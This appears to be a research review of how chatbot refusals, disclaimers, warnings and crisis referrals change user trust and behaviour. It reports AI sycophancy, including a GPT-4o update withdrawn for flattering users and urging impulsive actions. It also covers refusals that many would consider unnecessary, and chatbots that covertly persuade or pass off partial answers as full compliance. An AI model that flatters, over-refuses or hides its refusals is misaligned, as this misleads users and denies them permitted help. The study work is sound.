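# How refusals, warnings, disclaimers and crisis referrals change what AI users trust and do

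## Safety interventions and how their effects on people are tested

A safety intervention is anything an AI chatbot's provider adds to it to prevent users from being harmed or causing harm. ChatGPT and similar chatbots decline some requests, carry notices that their answers may be wrong, and show a crisis line number to people who write about suicide. Much of the published testing measures what the chatbot does, such as how often it declines requests or whether it shows the number. Other research measures how people respond, including whether they give up or ask again after a refusal, and whether they call the crisis line or close the window.

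Lawmakers already act on assumptions about how users respond to safety interventions. Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots (products made for ongoing personal conversation) to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026, *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*). *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes bills that would put warning labels on chatbots, on the assumption that a label helps people resist the chatbot's influence.

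### Five kinds of intervention

A refusal is a reply that declines all or part of a request, usually for reasons of safety or policy. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) gives a plain case: the company trains ChatGPT to decline requests for suicide or self-harm instructions. The harm to prevent is that someone follows them. (A chatbot can also give general information and leave out the usable detail without any statement that it is refusing. This is partial compliance, one of several styles of refusal that researchers compare.)

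A disclaimer is a standing notice that the AI may be wrong or is not a qualified professional. Typical wording is "This chatbot is AI, and may make mistakes." It is meant to keep someone from, for example, taking the wrong dose of a medicine because a chatbot stated it confidently.

Warnings name a particular way in which the AI may influence or harm the user. Ibrahim and colleagues tested a banner telling users that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." This banner warns of sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter users and agree with them. In earlier experiments, sycophancy made people less willing to make up after a quarrel. A notice that says only that the user is talking to an AI is an identity disclosure, which addresses the risk that users mistake the AI for a person.

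A crisis referral is a recommendation to contact a crisis line, a clinician or another person outside the conversation, so that someone at risk doesn't have only a chatbot to talk to. Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, runs a small AI model over conversations on Claude.ai to detect signs of suicidal thoughts. When the model detects them, a banner appears with ways to reach human help, such as the 988 Lifeline in the United States and Canada.

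Access restrictions limit who can use a system or how they can use it. Anthropic requires users of Claude.ai to affirm that they are 18 or over and disables accounts that it confirms belong to minors, because younger users are at higher risk of harm from chatbot conversations.

In practice, these interventions overlap. When ChatGPT declines a request for self-harm instructions, it also shows local crisis resources, so a study of that reply alone could not separate the effect of the refusal from that of the referral.

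### Opinions, behavior and outcomes

Any of these interventions can change what people think of the system, what they do next, and what becomes of them.

| Intervention | What people think | What they do next | What becomes of them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal | The chatbot is responsible, or useless | Send another message (re-engagement), send the refused request again (retry), or move to another tool (displacement) | Someone comes to harm through the information, or nobody does |
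| Disclaimer | Its answers deserve more or less trust | Act on the answer, right or wrong (reliance), or check it first | Health or money lost to a wrong answer, or kept |
| Warning | It is less objective than it seemed | Follow its advice or discount it | A friendship mended or lost |
| Crisis referral | It cares, or wants to be rid of the user | Use the help (uptake) or not | The crisis passes, or ends in injury or death |
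| Access restriction | The rule is fair, or insulting | Stay away, get around the rule, or move to another tool (displacement) | A young person is safer, or worse off elsewhere |

A change in one outcome often does not carry over to another. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the flattery warning lowered people's trust in the chatbot without reliably changing how far they thought themselves in the right. *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* describes a smartphone tool for people at risk of suicide. Participants rated its usability 76.7 out of 100 on average, but their use of crisis resources was low. Nepal and colleagues report that programs to promote help-seeking have, on average, improved attitudes toward seeking help without changing whether people seek it.

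It is also risky to infer an outcome from a user's behavior. If a user asks for something dangerous, gets a refusal and leaves, the provider's log looks the same whether the user dropped the idea or opened another chatbot.

### Kinds of study

The cheapest design is an audit, which has no human participants. Researchers send a chatbot messages from scripted or simulated users and score the replies. Nepal and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. Every conversation opened with a disclosure of suicidal thoughts, and every one drew a referral. The scripted user then declined help up to ten times. One chatbot almost always dropped the subject after the first refusal, while another was usually still recommending help after the tenth. Earlier audits that scored single replies could not have found this difference. In August 2026 the research organization Transluce published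 an audit of more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 model variants. Audits of any size cannot show whether a real person would have called for help.

A vignette study asks people to imagine a situation. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave each of 480 participants a request and a motive for it. For example, a participant might imagine asking for classic jokes, either as a humorist compiling a coffee-table book or as someone who wanted to use the jokes against a group of people. Participants then read a prewritten reply and rated it on 7-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness and frustration. This design isolates the effect of the reply well, because researchers can hold the request fixed and vary everything else. Its weakness is that participants didn't need the jokes, so a refusal had no consequences for them and the ratings record only their opinions.

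In a randomized experiment with live chat, participants have a real conversation with a chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues had 2,610 people discuss an actual dispute from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to take their side. They randomly assigned participants to see no banner, an identity disclosure, a flattery warning, or that warning plus a sentence on flattery's social harms. Random assignment should make the groups alike on average in everything except the banner, so a difference larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the banner. However, the study covered only a single eight-turn conversation inside a survey. The researchers also measured willingness to repair the dispute by participants' agreement with statements such as "I should apologize for what happened." Such stated intentions are considerably closer to behavior than trust ratings are, but the researchers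 did not check who apologized.

Some researchers study people's ordinary use of chatbots. *Safety Nudges* (2026) used a browser extension to record participants' own conversations for one week without safety notices and then one week with them. This before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the notices from anything else that changed between the weeks. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) randomly assigned ChatGPT users either to a control group or to a group whose extension blocked 36 AI services, and used surveys to measure well-being and social life as outcomes. But blocking AI altogether is a stronger intervention than any safety notice. All 2,895 participants had also agreed to abstain for $40 a week, so the study leaves out people who would have wanted more money to do so.

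In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns people who are using its product normally to either the current version or a changed one, then compares the two groups. Companies run these tests routinely but publish few of them. Published examples from 2025 and 2026 include *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), on Meta's social chatbots, and *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026), on an assistant that can pass users to human agents. Neither tests a safety intervention. Refusal policies are awkward to test this way because one group would have to receive answers that the policy forbids.

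The second of these tests still shows that a large change in what a chatbot writes can come with little change in what happens to users. In the new version, offers to connect the user to a human fell from 9.56 to 2.49 percent of the assistant's turns, while the rate at which users reached a human fell only from 8.56 to 8.20 percent.

An A/B test can also miss harm if the company measures the wrong things. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an update to the model GPT-4o did well in a small A/B test on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, though the company gives no figures. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update. It began to withdraw the update three days later because it flattered users, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The thumbs-up ratings were a proxy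 measure, an easily counted quantity used in place of the harm that matters, and they didn't reveal the harm because users liked the behavior that was bad for them.

Outside researchers who cannot run A/B tests can sometimes use a natural experiment, which relies on randomness that nobody arranged. A chatbot's wording depends partly on chance, so the same model may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer a nearly identical prompt in another. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, searched released conversation logs for such cases and compared how often users sent another message after a refusal and after an answer. If chance alone decided which users were refused, the difference is the refusal's effect. But some feature of the prompt that the matching missed, such as a trick phrase meant to get past the model's rules, could make both a refusal and another message more likely.

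Simple comparisons of users in conversation logs can overstate the effect of a refusal, because people who send risky prompts tend to leave early whatever the reply. In the logs of Koala-13b, an open model, users who met a refusal were 21 percentage points less likely to write again than users who got an answer. After Kireyev adjusted for the content of the prompts, the gap fell to 3 points.

Chat logs can also leave it unclear which of two things caused the other. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that after a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, the rest of the conversation ran more than twice as long on average. Romance may prolong conversations, or people who were going to talk for longer anyway may be more likely to reach it. Similarly, an Oxford group that Anthropic allowed to study patterns in its usage data in 2026 found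 that Claude refusing or disagreeing was associated with people pushing back, but either could have come first. Comparing two versions of a product does not establish cause either, unless users are randomly assigned to them. *Real-World Use of a Mental Health AI Companion* draws on data from 393,969 users of the wellness app Headspace, but the newer version had better memory and new content recommendations as well as stronger safety detection, so differences between the versions cannot be attributed to safety detection alone.

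Most public evidence on safety interventions comes from paid volunteers on Prolific, an online marketplace for study participants, and from people whose conversations appear in released datasets such as WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. The Prolific volunteers do not resemble people who message ChatGPT late at night. Kireyev describes the people in the datasets as largely enthusiasts and testers, and advises against assuming that effects would be the same size in consumer products. Anthropic says that a handful of labs hold the data on real use.

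### Reading the numbers

A percentage point is the difference between two percentages. The fall in offers of a human from 9.56 to 2.49 percent is a drop of about 7 percentage points, or 74 percent relative to the starting rate. Meta's results are relative, so an 8.8 percent "lift" in engagement means 8.8 percent more than the comparison group had, whatever that group's level was.

A study is preregistered when the researchers publicly record their hypotheses and planned analysis before they have the results. Without preregistration, a team can measure ten outcomes and report only the two that came out well, and readers cannot tell that the other eight were left out.

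A 95 percent confidence interval shows how uncertain an estimate from a sample is. If researchers repeated a study many times and computed the interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true value. For the fall in offers of a human, the interval runs from 5.8 to 8.1 points, so the change is clearly not zero. For the adjusted gap on Koala-13b, it runs from a loss of 6.4 points to a gain of 0.2, which includes zero, so the refusals may have had no effect.

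Ratings on a scale need a different measure, because a point on one questionnaire is not equivalent to a point on another. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around the average. In an invented example, people rate their trust in a chatbot from 1 to 7, with an average of 5.00 without a warning and a standard deviation of 1.4. If a warning lowers trust by d = 0.15, the average falls by 0.15 × 1.4 = 0.21 points, to 4.79. The average would fall by the same amount if 21 in every 100 people lowered their rating by one point and the other 79 kept theirs the same. If one person were picked at random from each group, the person who saw the warning would have the lower rating about 54 times in 100, compared with 50 if the warning had no effect.

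Ibrahim and colleagues chose 0.15 in advance as the smallest effect that would matter, which makes an equivalence test possible. A nonsignificant result on an ordinary test may only mean that the study was too small to detect an effect. An equivalence test can rule out every effect large enough to matter, by checking whether the confidence interval stays inside the threshold.

Their strongest label, which mentions social harms, did not meaningfully increase people's willingness to repair the dispute. The interval runs from −0.12 to +0.09, which excludes an improvement of 0.15. The label's effect on people's belief that they were in the right is unclear. The estimate is −0.09, and the interval, from −0.20 to +0.02, includes both zero and a useful reduction of 0.20. The same label lowered trust in the chatbot's performance by a statistically significant 0.11, although this estimate differs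 from the one for belief by only 0.02.

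## Four views of what safety interventions do to users

Researchers, clinicians and lawmakers mostly agree that chatbots need safety interventions, but they disagree about how those interventions affect users. Some think the effect depends almost entirely on how a refusal or referral is delivered. Others expect users to protect themselves once they know what they are dealing with. A third group thinks notices are a poor substitute for changing the chatbot, and a fourth thinks interruptions have downsides that too few people consider. Several of the people discussed below hold parts of more than one view.

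### Form decides

A chatbot usually can't know why a person is asking. In the classic jokes example, the humorist and the person with a bad motive type the same request. If the chatbot bluntly refuses everything that might be harmful, it turns away many people with ordinary reasons. Zheng and colleagues argue that these people become frustrated, lose trust and eventually abandon the system. They want developers to put less effort into guessing intent and more into improving how the chatbot declines.

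Zheng and colleagues favor partial compliance, which they call a "design philosophy" and not just a tactic. The chatbot answers in general terms and never announces a refusal. They cite research on politeness showing that people do the same when a flat no would strain a relationship. The approach is attractive for safety because the same reply gives the humorist something without making them feel accused, and gives the person with the bad motive nothing usable. This works only if that person stops there, and a vague answer invites a follow-up question. Zheng and colleagues still see substantial value in detecting intent, because it helps a chatbot refuse the right people.

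Clinicians make a related argument about crisis referrals. Question, Persuade, Refer (QPR) trains laypeople as "gatekeepers", who ask someone directly about suicide, persuade them to accept help and connect them with it. Nepal and colleagues think chatbots could borrow from this training, especially the persuasion step. Declining help is an expected response to a referral, because people with the worst symptoms tend to be the least willing to accept help, a pattern researchers call help negation. A chatbot that drops the subject when a user first declines therefore fails many of the people who most need the referral. A gatekeeper tries to understand what is keeping the person from getting help and works on that, rather than just repeating the hotline number.

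*AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to teenagers. The four researchers work at Crisis Text Line, a US service that people in crisis can text. They argue that giving a suicidal teenager a phone number leaves the next step to the teenager, who may fear being hospitalized or having their parents called. They propose research on whether a chatbot can identify these fears and gently challenge them. They also propose testing a "warm handoff," in which the chatbot connects the teenager to a human counselor in real time.

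*AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) is a primer that the nonprofit Partnership on AI prepared for a workshop of AI companies, clinicians and people who have themselves been suicidal. It says that the "form and manner" of a referral matter as much as the referral. It also argues that a chatbot which cuts off the conversation in effect abandons a person in crisis, and that this may itself be a harm. One person consulted for the primer asked whether chatbots could serve as the equivalent of gatekeepers, questioning people and directing them to care without being an emergency service.

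A good safety response also matches the level of danger. In an interview with Psychiatric Times (2025), the clinician Dr. Whiteside distinguishes someone who plans to act today from someone whose suicidal thoughts come and go. A chatbot might tell the first person, "Let's get you through the next 10 minutes," and offer a connection to 988. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten mental health professionals and six people who use chatbots for mental health support for *Beyond the Single Turn*. One of the professionals said clinicians grade risk by asking about a plan, the means to carry it out and earlier attempts, and become more concerned with each yes. In this view, current chatbots react too much to the surface wording of a message.

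Some of the same clinicians warn that keeping the user's goodwill has its own danger. Zuromski and colleagues worry that a warm, validating chatbot may leave young people feeling that they already have enough help, so they put off talking to a parent or a professional. Gatekeeper training, by contrast, aims to connect the person to help rather than make the gatekeeper their main support. Nepal and colleagues also concede that nobody knows how persistent a chatbot should be, or which kind of persistence leads people to get help.

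### Inform the user

The case for disclosure starts from the concern that AI systems can deceive users. *Chatbots Are Not People* (2023), by the advocacy group Public Citizen, calls human-like AI systems "counterfeit people" and argues that a system can deceive without having goals of its own if it systematically gives users false beliefs. On this view, the obvious remedy is to tell users the truth, most simply by saying "you are talking to an AI," which also leaves them free to continue.

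Some lawmakers expect identity disclosure to limit users' attachment to chatbots as well as tell them what they're talking to. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes the reasoning behind laws that require regular reminders, such as those in New York and California. People who keep hearing that a chatbot can't feel human emotion should be less likely to grow close to it or depend on it. In Kokal (2026), *Should chatbots remind you that they're not real?*, an interview for a Milwaukee radio station, the interviewer cites a health advisory from an American Psychological Association expert panel that also encourages developers to build in such notices.

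Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, keep the principle but want something else disclosed as well. They start from research finding that people resist persuasion more when they recognize that someone is attempting it. A notice helps with this only if it tells people something they don't already know. Nearly everyone who chats with a chatbot knows that it is one, so the identity disclosure that the EU now requires adds little. Users can't see who set the chatbot up or for what purpose. They also argue that covert influence is morally objectionable because it conceals its purpose, and that a label naming only the source leaves the purpose concealed.

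They use the EU's rules on political advertising as a model. A political advertisement must be labeled as one and name its sponsor. If the advertiser used personal data to choose the audience, the advertisement must also explain the main criteria. The equivalent for a chatbot would be a notice stating the position it will argue for and the instructions it has received. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr added such a notice to an identity disclosure, the chatbot's effect on people's opinions fell by roughly half. The identity disclosure alone made no meaningful difference.

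They acknowledge three difficulties. An organization could write a dishonest notice of purpose, so they want these notices to be binding and open to audit. People may get used to the notices. Disclosure would also hurt a government with a legitimate public message, since participants who learned of the chatbot's purpose thought worse of the campaign behind it. The proposal's scope seems to me at least as important a limit. It fits a chatbot that somebody has set up to persuade, but a general assistant that flatters people because of its training has no campaign behind it, so its provider would have to disclose a tendency instead of a purpose.

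Disclosure can also prepare people for a refusal. Participants in the study by Tang and colleagues wanted chatbots to explain their limits before a conversation becomes personal, so that a refusal doesn't feel like a betrayal. One therapist tells all her patients at the start that she must act if she becomes very concerned that they will kill themselves, and they can decide what to say knowing this. Another professional wanted a list of risks and warning signs, like the side effects on a medicine label. But one user gave medicine labels as an example of advice that people ignore. He said the label on a headache pill advises seeing a doctor after three days, and "approximately zero" people go. He was complaining about referrals, but his point also applies to warnings.

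### Change the model

A notice doesn't change how the chatbot behaves. Users have to correct for its behavior themselves in every conversation, even though many of them like the chatbot better when it agrees with them. Ibrahim and colleagues doubt that people can do this reliably, and their main example is flattery.

They contrast flattery with misinformation. A false news story makes a claim about the world, which readers can reject once a fact-checker flags it. Flattery affects how people see themselves, which is harder to discount. Earlier research found that flattery between people kept influencing them even when they recognized it as insincere.

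Ibrahim and colleagues suggest three reasons why a warning could fail in this way. First, a warning addresses people's considered judgment of the chatbot, but the influence may come from feeling understood and cared for. Second, people tend to accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them. Third, a warning may make people feel that they understand how the system works, and other studies have linked that feeling to more reliance on AI advice. If the third explanation is right, some warnings could make matters worse. Their experiment did not test which explanation is correct.

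They worry more about what they call "a false sense of protection." A person who has read the banner may trust the chatbot less and still be convinced of being right in the next argument with a partner. A legislature could make a similar mistake by requiring the banner and considering the problem solved.

Ibrahim and colleagues propose that the chatbot present several perspectives on a quarrel, or ask questions that help users think it through before it takes anyone's side. They believe this need not make chatbots less appealing. Their experiment can't show whether it would work, because every participant talked to the same flattering chatbot. The earlier experiments on quarrels offer better support because they compared flattering chatbots with others. OpenAI also changed its chatbot's behavior in 2025, when it withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update instead of adding a warning.

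The people who control a chatbot have to want this change, and they may not. Saltz and Leibowicz note that a company's goals of keeping a conversation going and being liked can conflict with what is safest for the user. A campaign may also deliberately instruct its chatbot to persuade people and to hide that it is doing so. These instructions may override better default manners in the underlying model, so the case for disclosure looks strongest in such cases.

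### Count the cost of interrupting

Many companies build companion apps, role-play platforms and customer service bots on another company's model. The model's provider decides what it refuses, but the app loses the users who leave because of those refusals. The app's owner can't adjust the refusals, and switching providers also changes the quality, speed and price of the answers. Kireyev calls a refusal a "churn driver" for such a business, meaning a reason for customers to leave. Safety training reduces harm but drives away some of these customers. The trade may well be worthwhile, but an owner who can't see how many people leave can't judge whether it is.

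Kireyev treats lost engagement as a drawback to weigh against the benefits of refusing harmful requests, and asks companies that measure one to report the other. Kireyev does not conclude that chatbots should refuse less, and acknowledges that a company could misuse the method to find out which refusals to drop for the sake of engagement.

Refusals also raise a safety concern, because a user who leaves after one may take the request elsewhere. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, estimate that strict policies at the companies with the best models allow weaker open models to compete for risky prompts. Making every provider follow the same policy would remove that advantage, but they estimate that it could also concentrate the market among the companies that already lead it. The estimates come from a website where people pick the better of two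 replies, so they measure preferences between answers, not whether refused users switch to another chatbot.

In a February 2026 opinion paper, Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, criticize mandatory reminders that a chatbot is not human. They say that users in relationships with chatbots already know this and become attached anyway. Many confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them or gossip, so a reminder could prompt them to confide more, which deepens attachment. A reminder may also hurt users who are isolated. In UW-Milwaukee's account, Laestadius says that hearing that the one thing that makes you feel supported isn't a person may leave you "feeling even more alone."

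Their gravest concern is that a vulnerable person who is told that the chatbot doesn't exist in this reality may want to leave this reality to join it. Campos-Castillo mentions a young person who expressed such a wish in a final message before dying by suicide. The message shows that the wish can occur, but not that a reminder causes it. Laestadius also told Kokal about users of the companion app Replika who described feeling suicidal after their chatbot behaved erratically, which is a much bigger disruption than a one-line reminder. The danger from reminders is plausible but not yet established, and the two researchers mostly word it that way. Laestadius says better evidence is scarce because researchers can't easily or ethically bring people in emotional crisis into a laboratory, and the chatbot companies hold the data on real crises.

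Crisis referrals can also have drawbacks. Saltz and Leibowicz report that some people avoid helplines for fear of being held in a hospital against their will. In the study by Tang and colleagues, a user who manages a disability was wary of 988 because a call could bring the police to someone's door for a welfare check. She also said that losing ChatGPT wouldn't give her a full social calendar and that she would just be "more alone and more sad."

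### Where the views are compatible

Researchers agree more about bare identity disclosure than the debate over the laws suggests. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, Ibrahim and colleagues, and Laestadius and Campos-Castillo all doubt that telling people they are talking to an AI does much to protect those who have chosen to talk to one. They disagree about what to do next. Laestadius supports guardrails in general and would prohibit chatbots from lying about what they are, which is also the core of the case for disclosure. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo do not want to abolish reminders. Michigan State University (2026), where Campos-Castillo works, presents their paper as a call to find the best way to give such reminders.

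Improving the form of a safety intervention often means improving the model too. Developers have to train a chatbot to use partial compliance, and Zheng and colleagues found that reward models, which score replies during training, often rank it lowest among the ways to refuse. The questioning style that Ibrahim and colleagues suggest for quarrels also partly resembles a gatekeeper's questions.

Partial compliance is much harder to reconcile with informing the user. Zheng and colleagues themselves say that it creates "an illusion of compliance." One user Tang and colleagues interviewed found that kind of softness worse than a plain refusal once she had learned to recognize it. She called it "camouflaged" and preferred refusals that showed her that something she wrote had triggered the system. She also liked a line in which Replika apologizes that it is still learning to talk about a topic.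 This puts the blame on the system rather than the user, but it isn't honest either if the real reason is a company policy.

The views also conflict over whether a chatbot should bring up help again after someone declines it. Clinicians want it to, but users who find referrals patronizing see each reminder as another interruption. Asking what keeps the person from seeking help might satisfy both, since it treats their reluctance as reasonable, but this approach hasn't been tested in chatbots.

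The predictions below are what a holder of each view would expect. I inferred the ones in italics from each view's reasoning, where the holders named above have not taken a position.

| Question | Form decides | Inform the user | Change the model | Count the cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do refused users stop? | *More do if the reply gives them something and doesn't accuse them* | *More do if they knew the limits beforehand* | *Only if the model also holds firm when they ask again* | Some leave the conversation, and others retry |
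| Do notices change behavior? | *It depends on the wording and the moment* | Yes, if they reveal something new, such as the chatbot's purpose | Not reliably; they change opinions of the chatbot | Reminders may do nothing, or make isolated users feel worse |
| Are referrals taken up? | More often if the chatbot asks about barriers or connects people directly | *More often if people know what will happen when they call* | *Seldom, while the chatbot itself seems like support enough* | *Less often where people fear the police or a hospital* |
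| Do users move elsewhere? | Fewer do after a considerate refusal | *Fewer do if refusals don't surprise them* | *Few do, if the improved model stays appealing* | Yes, some take risky requests to laxer tools |
| Which outcome should count? | Safety together with goodwill; for referrals, contact with human help | Whether people recognize an attempt to influence them and resist it | What people believe and do afterward, not how far they trust the chatbot | Harm prevented, weighed against users lost or distressed |

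## How people judge a refusal

People consistently rate refusals below answers. The evidence is less clear on how much careful wording can narrow that gap, or whether someone who dislikes one reply trusts the chatbot less afterward.

### Five replies to the same request

The most detailed test of wording is the vignette study by Zheng and colleagues. Each participant used four mock chatbots, one for each kind of risk: dangerous topics, offensive language, false information and privacy violations. They made two requests to each chatbot, one with an innocent motive and one with a malicious one, and rated each reply immediately, giving eight judgments per person and 3,840 in all. The requests themselves were neutral, such as one for classic jokes.

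GPT-4o wrote five replies to each request in advance: a full answer and four kinds of refusal. The table gives average ratings on scales from 1 to 7.

| Reply | What the chatbot does | Satisfaction | Would use again | Transparency | Frustration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full compliance | Answers completely | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.4 | 2.3 |
| Partial compliance | Gives general information without mentioning that it is holding anything back | 4.1 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 3.4 |
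| Explained refusal | Declines and gives a reason | 2.8 | 3.3 | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| Redirection | Declines and offers related information | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Direct refusal | Declines briefly, with no reason | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 5.2 |

Wording made a large difference. Compared with a full answer, partial compliance lowered satisfaction by about 1.4 points and a direct refusal lowered it by about 3.5. On all four measures in the table, partial compliance lowered scores less than half as much as a direct refusal did. Giving a reason mainly improved transparency and had a much smaller effect on satisfaction.

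Two earlier experiments had similar results. In *As an AI language model, I cannot*, Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024) compared brief denials with factual, opinionated and diverting ones. One experiment covered requests beyond the model's technical abilities, and the other requests that a policy ruled out. Participants found the brief denials more frustrating and less useful, and generally appreciated the diverting ones. Zheng and colleagues adapted three of their refusal types from this work and added partial compliance.

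Zheng and colleagues also conclude that a user's motive hardly matters. In their main analysis, how well a reply fitted people's expectations explained most of the variation in satisfaction, while motive explained almost none. The result for expectations is weak evidence of cause, because participants rated fit and satisfaction in the same survey, and someone annoyed by a reply will probably mark it down on both. The researchers controlled only the motive and the type of reply, so only those comparisons can show cause.

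Motive may also matter more than the paper concludes. It reports that people with malicious motives reacted worse to refusals, but the regression behind this claim is flawed. In one group of participants, the chatbots answered the innocent requests and refused the malicious ones. In the other group they did the reverse. Motive and type of reply therefore determine a participant's group, so a regression that includes all three cannot separate their effects. The published coefficients can still be added up to give average satisfaction for each combination of motive and reply. For direct refusals, the average is lower among people with innocent motives (about 1.7) than among people with malicious ones (about 2.4), the opposite of what the paper reports. For partial compliance, it is about 4.1 for both. Direct refusals seem to annoy people with innocent motives more, perhaps because people with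 malicious motives partly expect to be refused.

People also preferred compliance when their motive was malicious. By the same calculation, they rated the ethical appropriateness of a full answer at about 5.8 out of 7, against 4.1 for a direct refusal. Zheng and colleagues call this preference concerning, but it seems less so given the requests. In one malicious scenario, the participant asks how vaccines work in order to write a speech against them. Most people would probably expect a chatbot to explain vaccines to anyone. The ratings are therefore weak evidence about whether people want answers to obviously dangerous requests.

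### Refusals against answers in Chatbot Arena

On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors type their own prompt, read replies from two models, and vote for the better one or declare a tie. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analyzed 49,938 of these comparisons, all single exchanges with older models. A classifier trained on 3,500 hand-labeled examples sorted the replies by type and was 88 percent accurate on a test set.

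Normal answers won 36 percent of their comparisons. Technical refusals, in which the model cites a lack of information or ability, won 16 percent. Ethical refusals, in which the model declines for legal, moral or safety reasons, won 8 percent. Technical refusals won 13 percent of their comparisons against normal answers, and ethical refusals won 4 percent.

Ethical refusals did better on some prompts than on others. OpenAI's moderation tool, which detects content such as hate speech and instructions for crimes, flagged 30 percent of the prompts that had drawn an ethical refusal. Refusals won 11 percent of the comparisons on flagged prompts and 7 percent on the rest. They won 15 percent on prompts about illegal activity but only 5 percent on prompts about violent content. The unflagged prompts often involved things like lighthearted jokes or cheating in video games. Much of the penalty therefore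 fell on refusals that many people would consider unnecessary.

Longer refusals also won more often, by 9 percentage points for each standard deviation of length. Pasch takes this as a sign that people appreciate reasons and alternatives. However, length helped replies in general almost as much (8 points), so the advantage may have little to do with refusing. Refusals closer in meaning to the user's prompt also did slightly better, by 1.6 points per standard deviation. Even with these advantages, refusals won far less often than ordinary answers.

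Arena votes probably overstate how much a refusal bothers people in normal use. Voters often see the refusal beside another model's reply that does what they asked, whereas someone using a single chatbot sees only the refusal.

### Whether a moral reason makes it worse

Ethical refusals still did worse than technical ones after Pasch adjusted for the models involved and the length of the replies. Pasch suggests that ethical refusals seem patronizing because they imply a judgment of the user. That may be right, but the votes cannot show it because the categories record why a model declined, not its tone. Pasch's own example of an ethical refusal is a one-line apology with no moralizing.

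The prompts also differ. If someone asks for today's gold price, a model without live data can only make up a number or refuse for lack of data, and a voter may well prefer the refusal. If someone asks for a rude joke and one model refuses, the other can tell one.

In the vignette study, people preferred refusals that gave a reason, even though the reason could be that the information might enable harm. So people may prefer a moral reason to none. Neither study compared a moralizing refusal with an otherwise identical neutral one.

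This gap in the evidence matters more now that chatbots refuse differently. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, audited 16 models with 200 harmful prompts. Seventy percent of the refusals appealed to ethics, harm or the law, 23 percent gave no reason, and 6 percent cited the provider's rules. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologized in more than 90 percent of their refusals, while those from early 2026 apologized in 4 percent or fewer.

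Refusals on suicide and self-harm were gentler than most, but about 40 percent of them still presented the request or the intention behind it as wrong. Clinical guidance recommends a nonjudgmental attitude toward people considering suicide or self-harm, who may already feel ashamed. An expression of concern can also imply an accusation. When asked where to stab someone to paralyze them, one model recommended that anyone having thoughts of harming others see a mental health professional. Li and colleagues think replies like these could shame people or provoke them to argue, but they did not test how people react.

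### From a disliked reply to lost trust

In the vignette study, people's willingness to use the chatbot again was 3 points lower after a direct refusal than after a full answer. This large drop may overstate the loss of goodwill in real use. Participants had seen only one or two replies from the chatbot, so the refusal was most of what they knew about it. They also couldn't explain why they were asking, which might have got a real user an answer.

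The ratings are harder to interpret because participants were role-playing, and Zheng and colleagues could not confirm that they stayed in character. Someone pretending to be a blackmailer might report the frustration a blackmailer would feel, or their own relief that the chatbot refused.

Arena votes have a different limitation, because people are choosing an answer and not a provider. A person can vote against a refusal and still think the company was right to train its model that way. The voter also loses nothing by voting, unlike someone who gives up a chatbot they use every day.

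Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, came closer to measuring trust in a system. They showed 599 people 18 general-knowledge questions with prepared replies, some correct and some false. One group saw no refusals. The other groups saw two or four refusals, with or without a reason. Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5. At the end they rated the whole system on 13 items covering trustworthiness, competence and whether they intended to use it.

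People strongly disliked the individual refusals. Satisfaction with an unexplained refusal averaged about 1.2, close to the minimum. People were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, although they rated the false answers less accurate than the correct ones. Yet overall ratings of the system did not differ detectably between the groups, except that people who particularly dislike uncertainty rated the system that never refused about 0.4 points higher than the others.

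Explaining refusals helped only when they were rare. When two of the 18 replies were refusals, adding that the system had found too little or conflicting information raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.2 to 1.9. When four were refusals, satisfaction rose only from 1.2 to 1.4, which may be chance. Explanations probably can't remove the annoyance of frequent refusals. Refusing some questions also didn't lead people to rate the system's other answers as more accurate.

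This is fairly good evidence that people can dislike a refusal without thinking less of the system that gave it. It may not apply to safety refusals, which can suggest that the user has bad intentions in a way that a refusal for lack of information doesn't. Participants also had little at stake, and at least 14 of the 18 replies answered their questions. With about 120 people in each group, the study could also have missed a small drop in trust.

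### Training chatbots to refuse differently

Zheng and colleagues also tested nine models, all from 2025 or earlier, without special instructions. The models used partial compliance less often than other kinds of refusal. Reward models may be part of the reason. The researchers used five reward models, and GPT-4o as a judge, to score all five types of reply. Partial compliance tended to rank low whatever the user's motive, often last among the refusals, and several models ranked direct refusals first when the motive was malicious. This is possibly because models that score quality treat a deliberately vague reply as a bad answer. Training on these scores would make a chatbot less likely to use the refusal that people like best.

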